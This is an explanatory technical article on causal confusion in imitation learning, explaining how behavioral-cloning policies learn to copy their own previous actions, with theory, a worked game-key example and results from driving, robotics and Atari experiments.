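# Causal confusion in imitation learning: how policies come to copy their own previous actions

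## Behavioral cloning and the inputs a policy learns from

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that build a controller from recordings of an expert, instead of from hand-written rules or trial and error. Behavioral cloning is the simplest and one of the oldest (Widrow and Smith used it in 1964). An engineer records what the expert observed and did, then trains a function called a policy, nowadays a neural network, to predict the actions from the observations. Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that most large-scale robot control now relies on this kind of imitation.

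Causal confusion is one way behavioral cloning fails. The policy predicts the expert's recorded actions very well, but it relies on inputs that correlate with those actions and do not cause them, and it performs badly when it runs by itself. Often the misleading input is the previous action. Experts tend to hold the same action for many steps, so repeating the previous action predicts the recorded data very well. When the policy runs by itself, the previous action is its own, so after stopping a car it may keep the car stopped.

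### Training on recordings, running alone

The training is ordinary supervised learning, the procedure that fits an image classifier to labelled photographs. At each time step $t$ the recordings hold an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, say) and the expert's action $a_t$. A policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible action. For a policy that receives the last $H$ observations, the objective that Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give amounts to

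$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots, o_{t-H+1}).$$

Behavioral cloning chooses the parameters that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible, given what the expert had in view. With $H = 1$ the policy receives only the current frame, and with a larger $H$ it also receives an observation history. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, designers often minimize the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. The discussion below applies to that loss too.

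This sum measures how closely the policy matches the recorded actions, not whether it does what the designer wants, such as getting a car to its destination or keeping a robot upright. The policy can therefore be evaluated in two ways. Offline metrics are its loss or accuracy at predicting expert actions on held-out demonstrations. Closed-loop performance is how well it does the task when its own actions determine what it observes next.

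The gap between the two grades can be total. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a quadrotor policy on about 5.5 million frames of an expert planner flying through simulated forests. On held-out expert frames the median error of its velocity command was 0.02 meters per second. It then completed none of its 60 test missions. (This is a company preprint by a single author, in simulation only and with one training run per recipe, so the case shows that such a gap can occur and says little about how often.)

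Supervised learning assumes that the examples a model encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A policy breaks that assumption as soon as it acts. The difference between the situations in the expert's data and those the policy encounters is called distribution shift, and it lets small errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters. If the policy stayed in those situations, it would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. It can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$, because a single mistake may lead it into situations the expert never encountered, where its training gives no assurance that it will act correctly. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a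 run of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer runs the policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy reached, and adds these labeled states to the training data. The engineer then retrains the policy on all the data and repeats the cycle, so that the data come to include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes.

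The quadratic figure is a worst case, and later theory has qualified it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives an analysis in which the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the run, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the loss is logarithmic, like the one above. This result should be applied with caution. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which treats continuous control, points out that low error on expert data guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories, so the guarantee no longer holds once the policy has moved away from them.

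### Why designers supply the past, and what comes with it

Researchers give policies information about the past, despite the problems it causes, because a single frame is rarely enough. Wen and colleagues point out that a single image from a forward-facing camera omits the velocities of the vehicles ahead and any vehicle alongside. This is called partial observability. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their driving policy the car's speed along with a single image because, they argued, the policy cannot otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

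Other tasks need a longer memory. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated task in which a robot must put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. A lemon becomes invisible once it is in the bowl, so the current image doesn't show whether the bowl holds one lemon or two. Yet they observe that the most successful robot policies still work from the current observation or a short window of recent ones, and that adding history has often made policies worse.

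The inputs that fill these gaps also carry a record of what the expert has just done. Sometimes the designer gives the policy its previous actions directly, as an action history. Otherwise the network can infer the previous action from two consecutive frames that show how the car has moved, a speed reading, or an indicator on the screen. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction between conditioning on past actions directly and observing their effects through the dynamics of the world. It adds that some dependence on past actions is often essential for smooth control, so a designer cannot simply assume that every trace of them is harmful.

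Both routes were available to Lee's drone policy. Its inputs included the last velocity command, which in the expert data was within about 0.02 meters per second of the next correct one. To find out which inputs the policy used, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame and measured how much the output changed. The expert's actions in two such frames differ by a median of 1.13 meters per second.

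Replacing the last command with the one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 and brought it within 0.31 of the expert's action in that frame. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01, so the drone was flying in a forest without responding to the trees. Lee then trained a version without the last command, but it copied the measured velocity instead, from which the last command could be inferred. Replacing the velocity changed this version's output by 1.17 meters per second and brought it within 0.21 of the expert's action in the other frame. This version also failed every mission.

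### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two identical networks are trained to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well on the road.

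The dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so in nearly every recorded frame in which the expert is braking, the light is already on. A network can therefore predict braking almost perfectly from the light, with no use for the pedestrian in front of the car. It goes wrong only on the first frame of each stop, which costs little in a long recording. On the road that frame is the one that matters. The policy brakes only if the light is on, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, and so when a pedestrian steps out neither happens. (This is a thought experiment. The same authors' actual experiments, on control tasks and Atari games, are a separate matter.)

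In the car example, the pedestrian is a *cause* of the expert's braking, because adding or removing the pedestrian changes what the expert does. The light is a *nuisance correlate*, an input that is correlated with the expert's action in the data but doesn't cause it.

Telling the two apart requires an *intervention*, which means setting a variable rather than just observing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler's running time affects the slipperiness of the pavement. If the farmer looks only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, the season distorts the answer, because it influences both the sprinkler and the rain. The season no longer influences the sprinkler if the farmer sets it to ten minutes all year round. Setting a variable $X$ is written $do(X)$.

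In the car example, the expert is nearly always braking in recorded frames with the light on, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. But if the light were wired to a switch and turned on while the road was empty, the expert would drive on. The interventional probability $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is therefore no higher than it would be with the light switched off. Behavioral cloning fits the observed probability, but a policy that is driving needs the interventional one, because its own actions now set the light. A policy that brakes in response to the light and one that brakes in response to the road fit the recordings almost equally well.

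### Causal confusion, copycat, inertia

De Haan and colleagues defined causal misidentification as when "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions," though the name in their title, causal confusion, became the usual term. The definition also covers policies that don't copy their own previous actions. For example, if the recordings always showed a billboard beside the crossing where the expert slowed down, a policy that slowed for billboards would be causally confused.

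Wen and colleagues introduced the term *copycat problem* for causal confusion in which the nuisance correlate is the expert's previous action. They call this the most frequent form of causal confusion. In their example, a car is waiting at a red light that turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every step of the recording correctly except the one at which the driver pulls away, but when it drives the car itself, it never pulls away. They expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. The brake light meets both conditions, so the original example of causal confusion is also a copycat case.

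Driving researchers use a third name, the *inertia problem*. Codevilla and colleagues describe how a stopped car in the training data almost always stays stopped, which creates a spurious link between low speed and no acceleration. The policy then stops too often and has trouble restarting. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls this a special case of causal confusion. The connection to the copycat problem is less direct, because speed is not an action. But a speed of zero results from earlier braking, so a policy that stays stopped because its speed is zero is in effect inferring its previous action and repeating it.

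The literature uses the terms causal confusion and copycat problem loosely. Sobol Mark and colleagues introduce the copycat problem as "also known as causal confusion," but two sentences later warn that policies with long histories can also learn other spurious correlations, from irrelevant patterns in time. *Workspace Models* (2026) uses causal confusion to mean prediction from incorrect cues and copycat behavior to mean simply copying previous actions. Wen and colleagues treat copying as one kind of causal confusion, which is the easiest usage to keep straight and fits the original definition.

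Spencer and colleagues object to the word "causal." They argue that in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the policy's inputs include every relevant variable, so there is no hidden confounder in the technical sense. With unlimited data that covered every situation, behavioral cloning would find the right policy. They attribute the problem to distribution shift, made worse by feedback. The policy comes to rely on a feature that strongly predicts the expert's actions, and its own actions then alter that feature. They describe this as a latching effect, in which a robot that begins to brake keeps braking.

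The objection is a good argument against the terminology, but it doesn't change what happens. Both groups describe a policy that depends on an input that stops being informative once the policy is in control. They disagree about the solution. De Haan and colleagues look for the true causes, while Spencer and colleagues correct for the shift with the help of a simulator.

### The telltale sign

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, characterize causally confused agents by low loss on recordings and poor closed-loop performance. This is too broad to serve as a test, since distribution shift from any cause can produce both. De Haan and colleagues point to a more specific symptom, which requires comparing two policies, one of which receives more information. If that policy has better offline metrics but behaves worse, something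 in the extra input is misleading it.

Wen and colleagues stress that history-based policies assign higher likelihood to held-out demonstrations than policies without history, yet earn less reward. Overfitting would not explain this, because a model that has memorized its training examples does worse on held-out data.

Park and Levine removed the suspicion more thoroughly. They trained policies for a simulated robot arm on an endless stream of freshly generated demonstrations, so that there was no fixed dataset to memorize. The policies with history reached a lower loss and a lower action error, and could still do worse at the task. (This does not refute Spencer and colleagues, whose argument requires data that cover every situation. Park and Levine's demonstrations were unlimited in number but deliberately narrow, as human ones are.)

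Even so, the sign does not identify the cause. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may copy its previous action, or that a larger input space may simply give it more ways to stray from its training data, but they do not decide between these explanations. Held-out demonstrations cannot show which is right, because they also come from the expert. In a separate experiment that varied the scaling of the inputs and left out history, they compared each policy's actions with a fresh expert plan at the states the policy itself had reached. This error tracked success better than the validation error did.

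## Theory: why copying the last action lowers the training loss and persists once the policy acts

A short calculation can show why training would favor copying the previous action, although held-out demonstrations can't show whether a particular policy does this. The example below uses made-up numbers and doesn't come from a publication.

### A key that stays down

In a video game running at 20 frames a second, a key must be down in some situations and up in others, and the two are equally common. The expert always knows the correct key state and presses or releases the key on 5% of frames, about once a second. The policy receives the expert's previous action and the current frame. The frame alone indicates the correct key state 90% of the time, and its errors are independent from one frame to the next. Pressing the key changes nothing on the screen.

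A policy that copies the previous action is right on 95% of the recorded frames, and one that follows the frame is right on 90%. The log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave to the expert's actual action. For a policy that copies with 95% confidence it is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.199$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Following the frame with 90% confidence gives 0.325. A network that could use only one input would do better to copy.

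A network can use both the previous action and the frame, and Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them. The previous action gives odds of 19 to 1 that the old state is still right. The frame gives odds of 9 to 1 for the state it shows. When they agree, the odds multiply to 171 to 1. They disagree on 14% of frames, and then the odds are 19 to 9 for the old state, or 0.68 against 0.32. Using both lowers the loss to 0.119.

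If the policy takes the likeliest action, it still repeats the previous action on every frame, because the odds favor repeating by at least 19 to 9. The frame changes only how confident the policy is, so the drop in loss from 0.199 to 0.119 doesn't show that the policy has learned to choose its actions from the frame.

When the policy plays by itself, the situation may change while it is holding the key down, so that the key should now be up. The frame indicates "up", but the policy's last action was "down", and the odds are 19 to 9 for "down". The policy's only memory is its last action, so evidence from successive frames doesn't accumulate. The odds are the same on the next frame, and the policy never releases the key.

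A policy that samples from its probabilities does eventually stop repeating its old action. On each frame after the change, it does so with probability $0.9\times\tfrac{9}{28}+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{172}\approx 0.29$, so it takes three or four frames on average. It also changes a correct key by mistake on about 4% of frames. Over a long run it is right 82% of the time, the same as a policy that samples from the frame alone ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). Using the previous action therefore cuts the training loss by almost two thirds but doesn't improve accuracy when the policy acts.

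The policy needs a filter, a running estimate of the right state that uses the frames and does not count the policy's own presses as evidence. Suppose the filter starts with probability 1 that the key should be down, and two frames in a row show "up". After the first frame, the probability of "up" is 0.32. Allowing for another possible change before the second frame raises it to 0.34. The second frame then multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the probability to 0.82, and the policy releases the key.

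| Policy | Loss on demonstrations (nats) | Accuracy on demonstrations | Frames right when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous action | 0.199 | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the frame | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Combine both, take the likeliest action | 0.119 | 95% | 50% |
| Combine both, sample | 0.119 | 93% | 82% |
| Filter the frames only | between 0.119 and 0.325 | between 90% and 95% | the same as on demonstrations |

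Giving the policy more frames would not lead it to the filter as long as it also receives the expert's previous action. That action reveals exactly what the right state was one frame ago. Older frames are blurred pictures of the same thing or of something earlier, so in the training data

$$p(a_t\mid a_{t-1},o_t,o_{t-1},o_{t-2},\dots)=p(a_t\mid a_{t-1},o_t).$$

The older frames add nothing to the prediction, and training has no reason to use them. They become valuable only when the policy acts, since its last action then contains no news about the world. (Corrupting the recorded action on some training frames would make the older frames informative again.)

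A higher frame rate makes the copying problem worse. The policy that takes the likeliest action responds to the frame only if the frame is more reliable than repeating the last action, so in this example the frame would have to be over 95% reliable. At 100 frames a second, still with one change a second, it would have to be over 99%. Real images also have errors that last across frames, such as a pedestrian staying hidden behind a van, and a filter would then gain less than it does here. Experiments that measure copying are needed to show whether trained networks behave as this calculation predicts.

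### The graph and the intervention

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. The state at time $t$ is a list of variables $X^t=[X^t_1,\dots,X^t_n]$. Some of them cause the expert's action $A^t$ and the others are nuisance variables. The previous state and the previous action together form

$$Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}],$$

which influences every variable in $X^t$. This makes $Z^t$ a confounder, a common cause through which two variables correlate although neither affects the other. In the brake-light example, the last braking action switched on the light, and the last scene, with the pedestrian in it, carried over into the present scene, which makes the driver brake. The light and the braking therefore go together in the recordings.

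When the policy acts, its own actions help determine $Z^t$, so the correlations that ran through $Z^t$ change. De Haan and colleagues model any such shift as an intervention on the state. The quantity to learn is then $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$, the distribution of the expert's action when someone sets the state directly. Setting the state cuts the links from $Z^t$ into $X^t$, so only the true causes still affect the action.

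They prove that a learner whose answers match the expert's under every such intervention must have the correct graph. The proof assumes that the graph has the form just described, with no hidden influence on both the state and the action. It also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the probabilities corresponds to a missing link in the graph (two effects that cancelled exactly would violate it). The variables must also be separate factors, which the pixels of an image are not. The result establishes what a robust policy must have learned but doesn't provide a way to learn it from recordings.

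Statistical tests on the recordings cannot, in general, identify which variables cause the expert's action. In this graph, a variable should count as a cause if it adds information about the action once $Z^t$ is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a small task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with the previous action added to the state as a nuisance variable. The two true causes had 0.377 and 0.707 bits of mutual information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable had 0.654. Given $Z^t$, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would reject all three, and the nuisance variable scored highest. Because the car's motion is deterministic, the past already fixes the present state, which therefore adds no information about the action. This violates faithfulness in the recorded data, and De Haan and colleagues conclude that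 the learner has to intervene.

Spencer and colleagues base their objection to the word "causal" on the definition of confounding, under which state and action are unconfounded when $p(a\mid do(s))=p(a\mid s)$. The objection is correct for the state as a whole. The brake light is misleading on its own, but conditioning on the light and the road together gives the same distribution over actions as setting both. However, recordings determine $p(a\mid s)$ only for the combinations of light and road that occur in them, and they rarely include a lit brake light with an empty road.

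### When the inputs are enough

This separates two situations in which the policy's behavior looks the same. In the first, the right action can be worked out from the policy's inputs, and copying is a failure of data or optimization. If the frame in the key example were perfectly reliable, a policy that followed it would have zero loss, and the previous action would be redundant. Training could still get stuck on copying, because copying lowers the loss from 0.693, the value for a coin flip, to 0.199. If the previous action is easier to read than the frame, a network may learn to copy first and then have only the 5% of frames where the action changes from which to learn the rest.

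Assuming unlimited data, Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy and whether the expert sometimes visits the states the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy, so plain behavioral cloning is enough if the data cover all situations. The advice for this regime is to collect more data and use a bigger model.

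In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and reaches some states that never occur in the expert's data. Without repeated access to the expert, the learner cannot avoid a worst-case error of $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. DAgger reduces this to $T\epsilon$ by repeatedly querying the expert.

Between them lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The learner cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so that no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert. Behavioral cloning then has an excess cost of at most

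$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon),$$

where $u$ bounds the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. The held key shows where $C$ comes from. In the recordings, the previous action is out of date on 5% of frames. For the policy that never changes the key it is out of date on half of them, so $C$ is 10. An error rate of 5% multiplied by 10 is 50%, and that is exactly how often this policy is wrong.

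For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. The simplest version runs the policy in the simulator, estimates how much more often the policy reaches each state than the expert did, and weights the recorded examples accordingly. This removes the factor $C$ from the bound, which becomes $Tu(\epsilon+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated weights.

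This result is theoretical, and their experiments don't test it much. They trained plain behavioral cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 expert trajectories each, and it did about as well as the expert on most of them, which left ALICE nothing to improve. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, cloning scored 4605 against the expert's 4487. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it scored 3258 against 3554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done poorly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report that stronger optimization and different models gave reasonable performance. This supports their view that such failures came from training. It has less bearing on driving, where the policy often lacks information the driver had, and they say that these benchmarks are too easy to show the errors seen in practice.

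### When the expert knew something hidden

The original key example belongs to the other situation, in which the expert knew the right state but the policy has only unreliable information about it. Even the best possible predictor, with unlimited data, then misleads the policy that uses it.

Reweighting alone does not help in this case. In the 28 recorded frames where the previous action was "down" and the picture shows "up", the expert kept the key down 19 times. Weights that depend only on what the policy observes are the same for all 28 frames, so they leave this proportion unchanged. To change it, the weights would have to depend on the true state, which a simulator may contain but an ordinary recording does not. An expert who labels frames from the policy's own play supplies the missing information, because those labels show that the policy's previous action is a poor guide.

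*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyzes the same error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's behavior correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it does not know where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. The paper calls this *self-delusion*.

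The remedy is to treat the model's own action $a$ as an intervention. With $\theta$ for the hidden fact and $o$ for what the model observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a),$$

$$p(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a).$$

They differ by the factor $p(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. This factor is evidence about $\theta$ only if the expert, rather than the model, chose the action. In the key example, it corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

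Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on a bandit problem with five arms, where the best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. With ordinary conditioning, the imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. With the intervention rule, it found the best arm in all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the result. An imitator that counts its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, so every pull at least doubles them.

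Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, extend this to longer tasks. A context $c$ stays fixed through an episode, the expert knows it, and the learner has to find it out from the history. They compare off-policy methods, which learn from the expert's recordings only, with on-policy methods, which also let the learner act during training. An off-policy learner in effect uses

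$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}\pi_E(a_i\mid c,s_i)\,\mathcal T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\mathcal T$ the probability of the next state. The on-policy version drops the factor $\pi_E$ and keeps $\mathcal T$.

In their version of the bandit problem, with five arms and 2,000 steps, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched it for some noise levels and failed completely for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in one case out of five. When the expert was less consistent, the off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of noise levels. That fits the bandit arithmetic above, since a less consistent expert's action is weaker evidence,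 and the authors connect it to the smaller ratio $C$ in Spencer and colleagues.

Their theorems bound the average gap in reward between expert and learner over a very long run. For a learner that queries the expert, the gap is at most $H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$, where $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains in the end and $H$ bounds the reward the expert loses in recovering from any single mistake. For a learner that matches the expert's rewards by acting in the environment, without querying the expert, the gap is at most its remaining error. For an off-policy learner, the bound is the sum of its errors over the whole run, so early mistakes permanently add to it.

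They show that this can really happen with a learner that walks off a cliff at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its error rate goes to zero, but the probabilities add up to infinity, so sooner or later it falls and earns nothing more. (The cliff problem has no hidden context. It shows the price of early mistakes in general.)

The guarantees for on-policy learners have conditions too. The history must eventually reveal enough about the context, the policy class must be able to use it, and mistakes must be recoverable. A long-run average also gives little weight to anything that happens early. That is reasonable for a bandit but much less so for a car, where $H$ includes the harm from a crash.

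Swamy and colleagues ran tests on two simulated robots in which the expert observed a target speed that was hidden from the learner. Adding five steps of history lowered the average reward of behavioral cloning, while DAgger's reward did not fall sharply. They attribute the drop in behavioral cloning to copying, although they report rewards and action errors, which do not measure copying directly.

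### What interaction with the environment adds

Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme called counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts the expert's action, then takes an action of its own, and the expert reveals the correct action only after that. The loss applies to the prediction, while the episode continues from the learner's action. With a rich enough model, the prediction converges to $p(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t})$.

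The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different justification. DAgger usually helps by correcting for drift, an advantage that shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. With hidden information, the advantage remains even then because the expert's data are biased.

In general, recordings cannot replace the live expert here. Once the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to one that begins with the learner's action does not work either, because the hidden fact may have been different in that episode. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data would not solve this, and in 2021 they called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

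Swamy and colleagues go further and say that interaction is necessary to prevent copying. This is true in the worst case but not in general, as the held key shows. The player's actions there don't affect later frames, so a policy trained on the frames alone learns the filter from recordings and never receives its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues allow for another exception, in which the observations are so informative about the hidden fact that the extra factor hardly matters. In most control tasks, however, actions change what the policy observes next, so the observations carry information about past actions even when those actions are left out of the input.

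Other researchers study which inputs an imitator can safely use when the causal diagram is known. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that decides whether imitation over several actions is possible when the expert and imitator observe different variables. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, present a complete graphical condition for when behavioral cloning can match the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a past reading can contain information about a hidden context, so conditioning on it does not reveal how the expert would respond if someone set the current state.

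*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested how much the choice of inputs helps. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot crosses a maze with a compass whose reading depends on both the robot's hidden orientation and the wind. The compass predicts the expert's turns in the recordings but misleads the robot when the wind changes, so the paper's criterion for choosing inputs excludes it.

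Behavioral cloning with the correct inputs then reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one, and 30.8% with a humanoid robot on an even longer route. Small errors still compounded. Two methods that also learned from their own attempts reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal structure mostly failed. These tasks had confounding built in and came with the causal diagram, which an engineer working on driving would not have.

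*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) revisits the case without hidden information. It starts from the result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy. The result agrees with Spencer and colleagues' account of the easy regime.

Viano and colleagues show that querying the expert has a further benefit when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. With queries, the learner only needs to represent the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect from each action if the expert continues from there. This function can be much simpler than the policy, but without stronger assumptions, no method that uses recordings alone can exploit that efficiently. Their algorithm did best in tests where the learner's network was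 much smaller than the expert's. This is so far the most precise account of what querying the expert adds when the learner's inputs are sufficient. It does not cover an expert who knows something the learner cannot observe, so it does not answer the objection of Ortega and colleagues.

### When the previous action is a true cause

Smooth control is one reason for a policy to use its past actions. Spencer and colleagues also mention hysteresis, where the right action depends on which side the system came from. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leave it on or off as it was between those temperatures.

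Suppose the temperature is in that band 40% of the time, with the heating on in half of those cases. A policy that receives only the current temperature can't be right more than 80% of the time. To do better, it would need the previous action, or enough past readings to find the last time the temperature left the band. Copying its own last action is correct inside the band, and a mistake lasts only until the temperature next leaves the band.

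*Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction* (2016) studies a class of problems in which the next action depends on recent outside events and the policy's own recent actions, but the actions do not affect the outside events. The training goal is to match the expert in the states that the policy itself produces.

A policy also needs its past actions to interpret the observations that follow them. In the bandit problem, a learner can't learn anything from a payout without a record of which arm it pulled. The corrected formulas therefore keep the factors $p(o\mid\theta,a)$ and $\mathcal T$, which still contain the action. A policy should use its last action to interpret the latest observation, but not as evidence of what the expert knew.

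We can in principle distinguish the two roles by intervening on the previous action. Changing the thermostat's previous setting while the temperature stays at 20 degrees also changes its next action, but if someone secretly flips the expert's game key, the expert corrects it on the next frame.

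## Experiments that add the previous action to the input

A direct test of this account is to train the same policy twice, once with the expert's previous action as an input and once without. De Haan and colleagues did this on five simulated tasks, and later groups repeated the test on more games.

### Five tasks, with and without the action

In MountainCar (the hill-climbing car) and Hopper (the one-legged robot), the policy's input is a short list of numbers. In three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, the input is two consecutive frames of the screen. For each task, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and recorded its behavior. They then trained two identical networks on the same recordings.

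In the *confounded* version, the input includes the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, the action is an extra number in the input, and for the games it is a digit on the screen. The learner isn't told which number or which part of the screen shows the previous action. In the *original* version, random noise replaces the extra number, and the game screens have no digit. The noise keeps the number of inputs the same for MountainCar and Hopper, so a longer input can't explain a difference between the two policies.

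Every policy reached an error close to zero on held-out demonstrations. With the original input, the policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. With the previous action added, they needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy that received the digit had both lower validation loss and lower reward, as the calculation with the game key predicts.

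The two versions differ only in the previous action, so adding it must have caused the loss of reward. It is less certain how the policies used this information, because reward does not measure copying. In the games, the comparison may understate the effect, because the two frames in the original version already reveal something about the player's last action.

Whether ordinary inputs do the same harm is a separate question. De Haan and colleagues planted the action deliberately and in a very legible form. A test built that way shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. (For evidence from unaltered inputs, they point to a driving comparison by Wang and colleagues.)

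### Repeats on more games

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), Park, Seo and colleagues drew the previous action as a digit on the screens of 27 Atari games. The demonstrations were the last 20 or 50 episodes of a reinforcement-learning agent's training, and the policies received a single frame. With the digit, behavioral cloning scored lower in 18 games, higher in eight and the same in one. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, its mean score fell from 82.0% to 73.2%. Its median fell less, from 46.7% to 44.1%.

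This loss was almost absent in the three games of the original study. Cloning's score fell from 3.7 to 3.2 in Pong, well within the variation between runs, and rose from 226 to 241 in Enduro and from 3,782 to 4,221 in UpNDown.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained eight policies for each version of each game. Adding the digit lowered the average score in all 15 games, by a median of about 26%. The table compares the two studies on some of the games they share.

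| Game | Change with the digit, Park, Seo and colleagues | Change with the digit, Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DemonAttack | −34% | −64% |
| Qbert | −8% | −58% |
| Frostbite | −24% | −40% |
| RoadRunner | +2% | −30% |
| MsPacman | −25% | −27% |
| UpNDown | +12% | −25% |
| Enduro | +7% | −9% |
| Freeway | 0% | −1% |

Copying the previous action is correct more often when the expert holds each action for longer, and human players may hold theirs longer than an artificial agent does. That would explain the gap between the two studies, but it is a guess, because they also differ in their recordings, their training settings and the rules of the simulated games. Spencer and colleagues got reasonable performance from cloning on the original tasks after optimizing it harder. The harm from the same planted digit therefore ranges from nothing to more than half the score, depending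 on the game, the expert and the training.

The version of a game without the digit is not always free of causal confusion. Park, Seo and colleagues trained one cloned policy on ordinary Pong frames and another on frames with the scores covered up. The first did poorly on both kinds of frame, while the second did well on both. The scoreboard is a nuisance correlate in the original game, and it causes confusion that doesn't involve the previous action. Comparing Pong with and without the digit doesn't reveal this confusion, because the scoreboard is present in both versions.

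The planted digit became a standard test for remedies. Park, Seo and colleagues proposed hiding whole objects in the image at random during training. This raised the mean score by 32 percentage points in the games with the digit and by 33 points in the games without it. Higher scores in the games with the digit therefore do not by themselves show that a method has stopped a policy from copying.

Other remedies use records of where the human player looked, on the assumption that people look at what matters and ignore the digit. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, penalized a network for ignoring the places where the player looked. They reported that the resulting network beat plain cloning by 571% on games with the digit. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the same penalty on their own recordings and found a mean gain of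 0.8%.

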